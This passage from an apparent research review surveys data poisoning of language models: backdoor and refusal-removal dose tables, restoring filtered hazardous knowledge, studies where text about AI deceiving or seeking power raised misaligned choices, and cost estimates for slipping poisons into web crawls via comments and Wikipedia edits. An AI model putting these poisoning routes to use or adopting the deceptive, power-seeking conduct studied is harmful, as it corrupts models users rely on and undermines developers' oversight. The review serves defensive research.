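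The number of bad examples may not be enough to predict their effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some bad examples contribute more to misalignment than others, so two datasets with the same share of bad advice could produce different amounts of misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured rates depend on the model, the training setup, the judge and the scoring threshold, and that real misalignment can be hard to distinguish from a general loss of ability.

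### Comparing the doses

The table summarises these experiments. Its counts of clean safety examples include only the data used in the attack, not any earlier safety training.

| Experiment | Stage and model | Behaviour | Poison count | Poison share | Clean safety examples present | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 | 0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens | Not relevant to this behaviour | Worked at every size |
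| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B | Compliance after a trigger | About 30 to 34 | 3% to 0.03% | Equal to the number of poisons | 80% success, by the fitted equation |
| Qi and colleagues | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Compliance after a trigger | 100 | 50% | 100 refusals | 63.3% most harmful answers |
| Qi and colleagues | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo | General compliance | 100 | 50% | 100 refusals | 23.0% most harmful answers |
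| Qi and colleagues | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo | General compliance | 10 | 100% | None | 88.8% most harmful answers |
| Lee and colleagues | Fine-tuning, six open models | General compliance | 100 | 100% | None | At most 6% refusal |
| Guo and colleagues | Fine-tuning, several models | Loss of refusal from harmless data | 0 | 0% | None | Up to 85.7% attack success |
| Wang and colleagues | Fine-tuning, GPT-4o | Broad misalignment from health advice | 1,500 | 25% | No refusals, but 4,500 correct answers | Mild misalignment |
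| Wang and colleagues | Fine-tuning, GPT-4o | Broad misalignment from code | 4,500 | 75% | No refusals, but 1,500 secure answers | Mild misalignment |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Fine-tuning, GPT-4o | Broad misalignment from finance, health or legal advice | More than 4,500 | More than 75% | No refusals, but the remaining answers were correct | Noticeable misalignment |

The poison counts can't be used to rank the behaviours by vulnerability, because the studies repeated their examples a different number of times. Qi and colleagues trained on their ten harmful examples five times, which gave the model 50 exposures. Souly and colleagues showed Llama each of their 30 poisoned examples only once, so their attack used more examples but fewer exposures.

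## Are hazardous knowledge and ideas about AI easy to shift?

A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests can give dangerous help only if it has learned hazardous information, so some developers remove documents about hazardous science from the pretraining data. Descriptions of AI systems in that data may also affect safety, though more indirectly, because a model could learn from them how an AI is expected to behave. Both subjects may make up only a small share of the corpus, so a modest number of documents might shift what a model learns about them.

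### Removing hazardous knowledge and putting it back

Restoring hazardous knowledge and corrupting it are different tasks. Restoring knowledge that a developer has removed means training the model on true documents about the subject. Little in the earlier data contradicts these documents, so there only need to be enough of them for the model to learn from. Corrupting knowledge that a model already has means training it on false documents, which must outweigh the true ones. An attacker would normally want to restore hazardous knowledge, while a defender might want to corrupt it.

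In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested removing and restoring knowledge in models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used harmless material on topics related to biological weapons to stand in for dangerous information, and measured the models' knowledge of it with a multiple-choice test.

Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. That came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage on higher-quality text. On a set of labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. A weaker filter used a trained classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage and removed 4.96% of that stage's documents.

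Much of what the strong filter removed was probably ordinary biology. When the team used the classifier in both stages with a higher confidence threshold, it removed only 0.94% of documents from the main stage and 2.02% from the final one. If the subject made up about 1% of the main corpus, that would still be roughly 4 million documents. So the subject as a whole is not rare in absolute terms, although a particular hazardous fact within it could be.

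The strong filter reduced the model's score from 43% to 35% on a version of the test that excluded questions other models could answer from the options alone. When the model had to judge each possible answer separately, the filter reduced its score from 36% to 24%, about what guessing would give. Its average on four general tests hardly changed, falling from 56.1% to 55.5%. Anthropic also reported that filtering reduced a model's harmful knowledge without otherwise weakening it.

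O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 24,453 relevant scientific papers. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 updates and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred updates. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid a safeguard that the team had added to an unfiltered model after pretraining.

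Refusal is far easier to undo than filtering, since 100 harmful examples can almost eliminate it. This is probably because fine-tuning against refusal only has to change how a model uses what it already knows, while a filtered model has to learn the missing facts. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if they had a search tool.

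Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 updates can probably run thousands, but they expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. The papers they used came from a project whose data and tests cost over $200,000.

Results conflict on whether larger models need proportionally more training to regain what a filter removed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a proportion of their pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for protein models trained without viral sequences. The larger models improved faster with each update, but filtering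 had left them further behind.

### How much do missed documents matter?

Filtering out a rare subject removes little training data. If one document in 100,000 is about the subject, an accurate filter discards 0.001% of the corpus. But each document the filter misses is a larger share of the coverage of a rare subject than of a common one. A hundred missed documents would leave 10% of the coverage of a subject with 1,000 documents, but only 0.01% for a subject with a million. The first few missed documents may also matter most, since Gaber and colleagues found that each further exposure to a fact added less than the one before.

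How much this matters depends on how the documents get through. For the subject with 1,000 documents, a filter that misses 1% would leave only ten, possibly too few for a model to learn much. But an attacker who can get 100 true documents past the filter adds 100 regardless of how rare the subject is.

A rough calculation from O'Brien and colleagues' figures suggests that a filter can work despite missing many documents, when those documents are spread across a broad subject. If 1% of the 410 million main-stage documents were relevant and the strong filter missed 2% of those, about 80,000 got through. Yet the model scored no better than chance when it had to judge each answer separately. The real number could be quite different, because the team measured the filter's accuracy on a labelled set with a much higher share of scientific papers than the web.

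*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how missed text affects attempts to keep knowledge out of a model. The researchers trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the knowledge to be removed, and deliberately left some Spanish text unlabelled. With ordinary filtering, the models' ability to predict Spanish improved quickly when the filter missed even a little Spanish text.

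They compared this with a method that confines the unwanted knowledge to a small, removable part of the model. Their largest model of this kind had 64 million parameters, and in each block they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units. Training on text labelled as Spanish could change only the reserved parameters, which were switched off during training on text labelled as English. Training on unlabelled text could change every parameter. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

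Most of what the model learned from unlabelled Spanish text disappeared as well. Shilov and colleagues suggest that once some parameters specialize in a subject, further text about it mainly changes those parameters, whether or not it is labelled. To measure what remained, they calculated how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to learn the same amount, and divided that by the amount of unlabelled Spanish text. They call the result leakage, and for ordinary filtering it is 1 by definition. In one case, the model retained only as much from 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.007. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled.

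These percentages may not apply to a rare subject. Spanish made up more than half of the training text by Shilov and colleagues' figures, so missing 1% of it would leave about 7 million tokens. They also tested the method on Wikipedia with a 254-million-parameter model, where the unwanted subject was biology, 3.7% of the text. For a given level of general knowledge, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did, but training took about 5% more computing power. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million for a method designed to erase knowledge after pretraining.

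Filters can also miss passages in documents on other subjects. Rathi and Radford compared removing whole medical documents with removing only the medical words and passages within documents. When they removed documents, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. When they removed words and passages, it did only as well as one trained with about one seven-thousandth. They describe filtering as highly sensitive to labelling errors. But with enough computing power for pretraining, they could make even a poor classifier effective by having it also remove text it labelled as medical with less confidence, though this removes more useful text.

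Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models will need more accurate filters. They cite Souly and colleagues' finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. If so few documents can also teach hazardous knowledge, a filter that misses a constant percentage of hazardous documents will miss too many as the corpus grows. But hazardous knowledge may take more documents to teach, because useful knowledge of a subject may consist of thousands of separate facts, whereas a backdoor that produces gibberish is one simple rule.

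Rathi and Radford instead found that filtering became more effective as models grew. They measured how far a filtered model fell behind an unfiltered one. A larger filtered model can fall further behind and still know more about the subject than a smaller one, so the two views are compatible. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports that leaving only 3% of the text on a subject delayed learning in models with 1 billion parameters. The delay, measured by how much further the model's general prediction error had to fall, was 0.97 nats for the programming language Rust, 0.62 for astronomy and 0.29 for Chinese. A filter that is adequate for one model may therefore be inadequate for a more capable one, and may work better for some subjects than others.

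None of these studies varied a subject's density while keeping the number of documents missed by the filter fixed, which would show whether each miss matters more for a rare subject. *DETER* (2026) describes training that actively suppresses a subject during pretraining, but its experiments did not systematically vary how accurately a classifier identified the relevant text.

### False documents as a defence

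If a filtered model knows little about a subject, it should have little knowledge that conflicts with false documents, and training on them might make the true information harder to learn later. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with two altered versions of the scientific papers they had used for fine-tuning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote one version with errors that a non-expert would probably not notice and another that was wrong throughout and partly nonsensical. The researchers added each version to the final stage of pretraining for a strongly filtered model.

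The defence mostly failed. On multiple-choice questions, the models seemed slightly slower to relearn the true information during fine-tuning. On other tests, the false documents raised the models' scores more often than they lowered them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions, and that rewriting each paper separately failed to create a coherent set of false beliefs.

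Slocum and colleagues were more successful at planting false facts, but they usually used 40,000 documents that all supported the same fact. The 24,453 altered papers must have contained thousands of unrelated errors, so the model may have seen most of these errors only a few times. Even when true documents are scarce, a false claim probably has to be repeated consistently to take hold.

This experiment does not show how hard it is to corrupt hazardous knowledge that a model already has, because both models had been filtered first. One also scored no better than guessing on one test before the team added any false documents, so that score had little room to fall. The closest evidence on corruption is the vaccine misinformation experiment, in which 2,000 false articles had a modest effect on a subject with many true documents.

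O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering training data works well against precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small part of its data, but poorly against general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. They tested this on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of them trained only on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than the other, and was much more likely to comply with a harmful request when the prompt included examples of compliance. A model can learn such a tendency from many kinds of text, so there may be no small group of documents for a developer to remove or an attacker to outweigh.

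### What models read about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI systems deceiving people or seeking power makes it more likely to choose such actions, which they call misaligned. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents.

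They estimated how common text about AI is using a list of terms that included fictional machines such as HAL 9000, AI companies, and general phrases such as "large language models". The list also flagged documents that mentioned something like a robot alongside a word such as "dangerous". Overall, it flagged 9.30% of the documents in the main stage and 7.88% in the later one. They designed the list to catch all 230 known examples, even if it also flagged many harmless documents, so text that shows AI systems behaving badly is probably much rarer.

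Tice and colleagues trained one model without the flagged documents. For others, they kept all the ordinary text and added synthetic news articles, research papers, lectures and stories in which AI systems faced important decisions and behaved either well or badly. They added these at about 1% of the tokens throughout pretraining, during the later 50-billion-token stage only, or in a short extra stage at the end, where they made up half the text.

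Each test question gave the models a situation and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The synthetic documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The table shows the share of misaligned choices on those questions before and after post-training.

| Change to the pretraining data | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
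| None | 0 | 45% | 35% |
| Flagged text about AI removed | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| AI behaving badly, throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 27% |
| AI behaving badly, later stage only | 500 million | 67% | 45% |
| AI behaving badly, extra final stage | 500 million | 74% | 46% |
| AI behaving well, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% |
| AI behaving well, later stage only | 500 million | 6% | 24% |
| AI behaving well, extra final stage | 500 million | 1% | 15% |

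On another 1,503 questions, for which the team had written no documents, examples of good behaviour throughout pretraining reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%. Examples of bad behaviour throughout pretraining had no effect, but adding them only in the extra final stage raised the rate to 68%. The models had therefore learned something more general than the right answers for particular situations.

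Post-training on the public Olmo 3 Instruct data reduced most of the differences but did not remove them. The model trained on text about bad behaviour in the extra final stage made misaligned choices 29 percentage points more often than the ordinary model before post-training, and 11 points more often afterwards. For the model trained on text about good behaviour throughout pretraining, the difference shrank from 36 points to 22. These comparisons are approximate because the prompts differed slightly between the two tests.

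After post-training, the model that had been trained on text about bad behaviour throughout pretraining made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. They could not explain why this model had also made fewer misaligned choices as training on such text continued in the later stage of pretraining.

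Post-training may have left so much of the difference in place because little of its data was relevant. Its safety examples mostly concern toxic content and help with dangerous activities, but the test concerns deception and power. So less clean data may have counteracted the behaviours Tice and colleagues planted than the number of safety examples suggests.

The effects also lasted through further fine-tuning on 1.9 million harmless conversations. However, even the model trained on text about good behaviour throughout pretraining became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice in a narrow domain.

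These results come from a single training run for each data mixture, and from models much smaller than the best current ones. The test also had each model choose between two actions, so it does not show what the model would do if it could act on its own.

### Did the subject's density matter?

Some of Tice and colleagues' other models provide evidence on whether sparse text about AI is easier to outweigh, although the team did not set out to test this. They added the same examples of good behaviour to data with the flagged documents and to data without them. If ordinary text about AI opposed the examples, the examples should have had more effect where the team had removed that text.

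The examples did not clearly have a larger effect in the filtered data. When they appeared throughout pretraining, misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% with the unfiltered data and from 31% to 4% with the filtered data. After post-training, the rates were 13% and 16%, respectively. But there may have been too many examples to show whether it mattered how common ordinary descriptions of AI systems making such choices were. The examples could have far outnumbered those descriptions in both datasets, and the lowest rates were already close to zero.

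The content of the text about AI seems to have mattered more than the amount. Tice and colleagues also tried about 880 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which the hero has a loyal AI companion. These stories reduced misaligned choices much less than 500 million tokens of documents about important decisions did. The stories were also less similar to the test questions, which may explain part of the difference.

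Timing also mattered, and neither the total number of examples nor their share of the data predicts the results without it. The same 500 million tokens about bad behaviour led to 67% misaligned choices when they made up about 1% of the later stage, and 74% when they made up half of the extra final stage. Their share was about fifty times larger in the extra stage, but the increase in misaligned choices was fairly small, and the extra stage also came later. Ten times as much text, spread over all of pretraining, led to only 51%.

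All of these doses were broad changes to the training data. The synthetic documents averaged about 740 tokens, so 500 million tokens would be roughly 680,000 documents, about 2,700 times as many as it took to plant the gibberish backdoor. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount of text would be enough as models and corpora grow. They found that misalignment rates usually settled soon after the later stage began, which suggests that a smaller dose could have worked. But even by their first measurement in that stage, after 8.4 billion tokens, training would have included more than 100,000 synthetic documents.

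## Do small poisons reach a training set and survive later training?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers put the poisons into the training data themselves. An outsider would have to get them through crawling and filtering, and their effect would then have to survive post-training. Needing only a few hundred poisons helps an attacker little if nearly all of them are lost before training.

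### Getting into the data

In 2023, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues were the first to show that an outsider could alter web-scale datasets in practice. Their paper, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten datasets that are lists of web addresses, so what a developer downloads may differ from what the dataset's makers saw. The team estimated that controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images, would have cost $60. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images, many times the number that changed a concept in the Nightshade experiments.

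An attacker in this position can replace existing images but not their captions, which makes a rare concept harder to reach. If the 0.01% were spread evenly across subjects, a concept with 2,000 images would most likely include none that the attacker could replace. Rarity lowers the number of poisons an attacker needs but also leaves fewer existing examples to tamper with, so a rare target is most attractive to someone who can add new ones.

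Carlini and colleagues searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already used this attack and found none. They told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the vulnerability, and the maintainers of six added checks that reveal altered content.

They also showed that false edits to Wikipedia could end up in the copies that developers train on, even if volunteers soon correct the live page. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used this work in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* to estimate how much of a language model's data such edits could reach. With 6.5% of Wikipedia open to tampering, and Wikipedia supplying 4.3% of the data for an early OLMo model, their estimate was up to 0.27% of the total. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the newer collection behind Olmo 3, so the same calculation gives about 0.004%. The two figures are not strictly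 comparable, because the first counts tokens and the second counts documents. But 0.004% of a billion documents is about 40,000, far more than the 250 that planted the gibberish backdoor.

Most pretraining text comes from web pages, many of which carry comments from the public. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated the chance that such a comment ends up in a training set. They inserted comments into stored copies of 181,857 Common Crawl pages and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3.

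| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has public comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes quality filters | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and about 0.13% of all attempts make it through the whole chain. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the training set would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Most would fail immediately because the page has no comments. Graf and colleagues estimate between 100,000 and 1 million attempts and think automated posting could achieve that.

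The true number could be higher, because the first stage counts every page that shows comments. In a separate count, only about 23% of such pages accepted comments from people without an account. If the rest were closed to an attacker, the number of attempts would exceed 800,000. The inserted comments also averaged 37.5 words, whereas the 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues held about 1,700 tokens each. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. The estimate also depends on one developer's filters and has not been tested on live websites.

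Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, a comparison that only holds for an attacker who comments on every page in the crawl. For an attack on a single concept, the rate determines how many attempts the attacker needs for each poison that gets through. Under the illustrative rule used earlier, a concept with 1,000 clean documents takes 220 poisons and one with 100,000 takes 2,200. At 0.13%, those become about 170,000 and 1.7 million attempts, so the rarer concept still takes a tenth as many if the filters treat both subjects alike.

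The filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a short comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. Ordinary comments survived filtering at a similar rate, 7.2%, and repeated attempts to improve the inserted text did not significantly raise its chances of surviving. Advertisements did not offer a route into the training data. The team examined over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no advertisement with text that a language model could learn from.

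### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how much of a poison survives this rewriting by using GPT-4o mini to rephrase about 300 poisoned pages of each kind.

| Kind of poison | What they looked for afterwards | Share of pages that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |
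| Harmful answer after a trigger | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the prompt after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |

Rewriting preserves meaning and discards odd strings of characters, so it removes backdoors much more often than false claims. An attacker would need about 21,000 gibberish documents for 250 to survive rewriting, but fewer than 400 for a claim about a company. A harmful answer that has lost its trigger can still teach a model to comply with harmful requests. It then works as a general attack on refusal, and clean examples of refusal contradict it directly.

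### What post-training leaves

Graf and colleagues tested whether poisoned text still affects a model once it has become an assistant. They fine-tuned the models from the preference experiment described earlier on the chat and safety parts of the Olmo 3 post-training data, which contained no poison. The poisons had favoured one company in each of three pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For models with poison in 0.1% of their pretraining tokens, the table shows how many percentage points more often they preferred the favoured company than clean models did.

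| Parameters | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining shifted all five models by about the same amount, but the larger ones lost much more of the shift in fine-tuning. The two largest kept only one to three points, and some of that may be noise, since each pair of companies had 20 test prompts. Part of the loss could come from testing the fine-tuned models in a chat format that the poisons had not used.

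The lower doses offer some evidence on whether the number or the share of poisons matters. Given the paper's training budget, a 0.01% share for the 65-million-parameter model and a 0.001% share for the 709-million-parameter model both come to somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens. The shifts before fine-tuning were 9.5 and 11.1 points, respectively, even though the larger model's share was ten times smaller. Clean text about the companies must have grown roughly in proportion to the corpus, so the poison-to-concept ratio also fell about tenfold without weakening the attack. As in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the larger model may have learned more from each poison, which could hide some of the effect of dilution.

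Zhang and colleagues had earlier run a broader test on models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens and usually poisoned 0.1% of them. That is 100 million tokens, over 200 times as many as in the 250-document attack, so most of their results are not about small poisons. After pretraining, the models went through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning for helpfulness and safety.

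Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after later training. In one, a trigger made the models produce gibberish for up to 100% of prompts. In another, a trigger made them repeat the text they had been given, which could expose private instructions. Poisoned models above 1 billion parameters leaked more text than clean models did under a handcrafted attack. A third attack used no trigger and changed the models' preferences in comparisons, such as HP against Epson printers, or made false comparisons of fact more likely. The fourth was meant to make models comply with harmful requests after a trigger, but it did not consistently increase unsafe answers.

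The team tried smaller doses only for the gibberish backdoor, which clearly persisted when 0.001% of the data, or about 1 million tokens, was poisoned. This is the best evidence that a fairly small poison can outlast post-training, but ordinary post-training data never contradicts the gibberish behaviour. The backdoor would hardly survive rewriting.

### Does dense safety training explain the failed attack on refusal?

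Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety training overwrote the backdoor against refusal. Concept density may explain this, because the post-training data contained many safe answers to harmful requests, but probably little or nothing about printers and no examples of the gibberish trigger. So only the attack on refusal was countered by many clean examples at that stage. The safe answers also matched that attack unusually well, because they came from the same dataset as the poisoned requests.

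However, the models may never have learned to comply with harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well the attack worked before post-training, and they suggest their models may have been too weak to answer such requests coherently. The models were trained on only about 5% of the data in a full OLMo run. The trigger still had a strong effect after safety training, but it often produced incoherent text. Safety training therefore did not erase the trigger. It may have removed only the harmful behaviour, or the models may have learned little of that behaviour before safety training.

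Other results also make the density explanation doubtful. When Souly and colleagues planted a similar backdoor during fine-tuning, it worked even though the data contained one clean refusal for every poisoned example. Zhang and colleagues note that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found safety training ineffective against backdoors planted by fine-tuning. In both cases, the model could already do what the poison taught. Refusals that lack the trigger may do little against such a backdoor.

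The preferences between companies faded even though the chat and safety examples probably included very few comparisons of Boeing and Airbus, so an effect can also shrink without many examples that contradict it. Post-training may weaken many things learned in pretraining just by changing the model's style and habits. Continued pretraining on clean data also weakens backdoors, though slowly.

A researcher could settle this by pretraining one capable model with a backdoor against refusal, confirming that the backdoor works, and then post-training copies on different numbers of refusals. The researcher could do the same with a second backdoor that triggers a harmless behaviour, such as answering in German, using the same numbers of contradicting examples. If both backdoors faded at the same rate, density would explain the result. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, contradicting examples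 nearly removed the switch to German, so the protection, where it exists, does not seem to be specific to safety.

### Campaigns on thinly covered subjects

The best-known campaign that may be aimed at training data is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, reports that the French agency VIGINUM exposed over 190 of these sites in February 2024. The sites published more than 3.6 million articles that year. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the misinformation tracker NewsGuard counted 150 sites, of which about 40 are in Russian and have addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own.

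The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots more than people, a tactic often called LLM grooming. *TildeOpen LLM* removed the network's sites from its pretraining data to guard against this.

All 3.6 million of the network's articles would make up about 0.0014% of the 252.6 billion crawled documents that the Olmo 3 team started with. But a few dozen of them could be most of what exists on a claim about one village in eastern Ukraine. Researchers use the term "data void" for a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

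### Effects through live search

Most chatbots can now search the web while answering, so a false article can affect an answer within days of appearing, without entering a training set. Nearly all the evidence about the Pravda network and similar sources concerns this route.

NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions and that the 33% included answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% (34) cited the network, almost all in response to narrow questions that mainstream news had not covered.

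Alyukov and colleagues take this as evidence for data voids and against grooming, because they expected grooming to affect many kinds of question. But both explanations could be true. If rare subjects are the easiest to poison, a successful grooming campaign would show up first on narrow questions, and the team notes that someone may create a data void deliberately.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked only about data voids and got much higher figures. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all answers. For example, Mistral stated that Russia had captured the village of Volnoye, while Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry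 of Defence and said it could find no independent confirmation. GDI did not ask comparable questions about well-covered subjects, so the test cannot show how much of the problem comes from thin coverage.

The largest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), points the other way. It examined 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about the Latvian election of 2026. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Latvian had the lowest rate even though it has by far the smallest web of the three languages, and hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile citations, while openly Russian state media and institutions dominated. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the hostile citations mainly to how the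 assistants choose sources. However, they counted citations, and the answers were generally factual, so a data void may still matter more for whether a chatbot repeats something false.

Two other audits found similar levels of exposure. ISD, a think tank, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine and found that almost a fifth of their answers included Russian state-attributed sources. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes a study by Demos, another think tank, in which about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation.

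### Effects through training

Alyukov and colleagues found little evidence that the Pravda network has changed models through training, but they could not rule it out because the chatbots they tested were connected to search engines. A cleaner test would use chatbots with search turned off and questions about claims that had appeared only on the network's sites before the model's training cutoff.

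The evidence is stronger for Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open training set, for text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found it in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, but in between 3.28% and 23.98% of those that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from this material, so they were probably trained on it.

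To test the effect of scripted Chinese state news, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, and then gave it ordinary post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese state news and a random sample of Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. The original model had seen relatively little Chinese, and the new articles arrived in a separate stage with no opposing text, so ordinary pretraining would probably require more than 6,400 articles to produce the same effect. The team believes that the influence of state news on commercial models has so far been indirect and unintentional. The study therefore shows that slanted text can enter a training set and that its effect can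 survive later training, but it doesn't show that anyone has run a successful poisoning campaign.

Languages with little text online are more exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted pages from state media in FineWeb, a family of open pretraining sets. They made up 0.19% of the English text in 2025, but 17.8% of the Uyghur, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian text. These figures include independent public broadcasters, which supply all the state media pages in Māori. Outlets under state control account for 58.5% of the state media pages in Uyghur, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages.

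Counting pages by publisher probably understates the exposure. Li and colleagues attribute 0.2% of Chinese pages to state outlets, about an eighth of the share that Waight and colleagues found by matching text. The two teams studied different datasets, but only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other sites, where a filter that blocks a list of publishers would miss them.

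## What protects concepts with few examples?

Filters miss some poisons, so developers also need defences that work when some get through. Several of these work worst on rare concepts because they depend on clean examples, which rare concepts lack.

### Adding clean examples

The simplest defence is to add clean examples of the concept. At the 2% ratio from the Nightshade experiments, an attack would take 40 poisoned examples for a concept with 2,000 clean ones, and 400 for a concept with 20,000. If the model also needs a fixed 200 poisoned examples to learn anything, the totals are 240 and 600, so ten times as much clean data makes the attack only 2.5 times as large.

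At 2%, the developer has to add 50 clean examples for each extra poison. Developers can write more refusal examples as needed, although too many make a model refuse harmless requests. For an obscure company, another 18,000 true documents may not exist. A language model could reword the existing ones, but Graf and colleagues found that false claims usually survive rewriting, so this would also multiply any poisons among the originals.

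More clean data can also strengthen a backdoor. When Clarke and colleagues added matching clean examples to the poisons for Gemma 3 4B, the rate of German answers after the trigger rose from 0% to 98.7%. Extra clean examples are therefore a safer defence against false claims or general attacks on refusal, which they contradict, than against backdoors.

### Training many models and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a classifier defence whose guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts, based only on that example's content. The developer trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on the label of each new input. Each poisoned example can enter only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

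Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winning label and n₂ the number for the runner-up. A poison that switches one model from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two votes. The answer therefore cannot change as long as the number of inserted or deleted examples is no more than

(n₁ − n₂) / 2

rounded down. (If a tie would go to the runner-up, the gap counts as one vote smaller.) With 50 models split 35 to 15, the answer is safe against 10 insertions. Even a unanimous vote guarantees no more than k/2. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, one deletion and one insertion.

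The table shows the guarantee's results on three sets of images. The last column gives the number of changes that at least half of the test images could provably withstand.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy without poison | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
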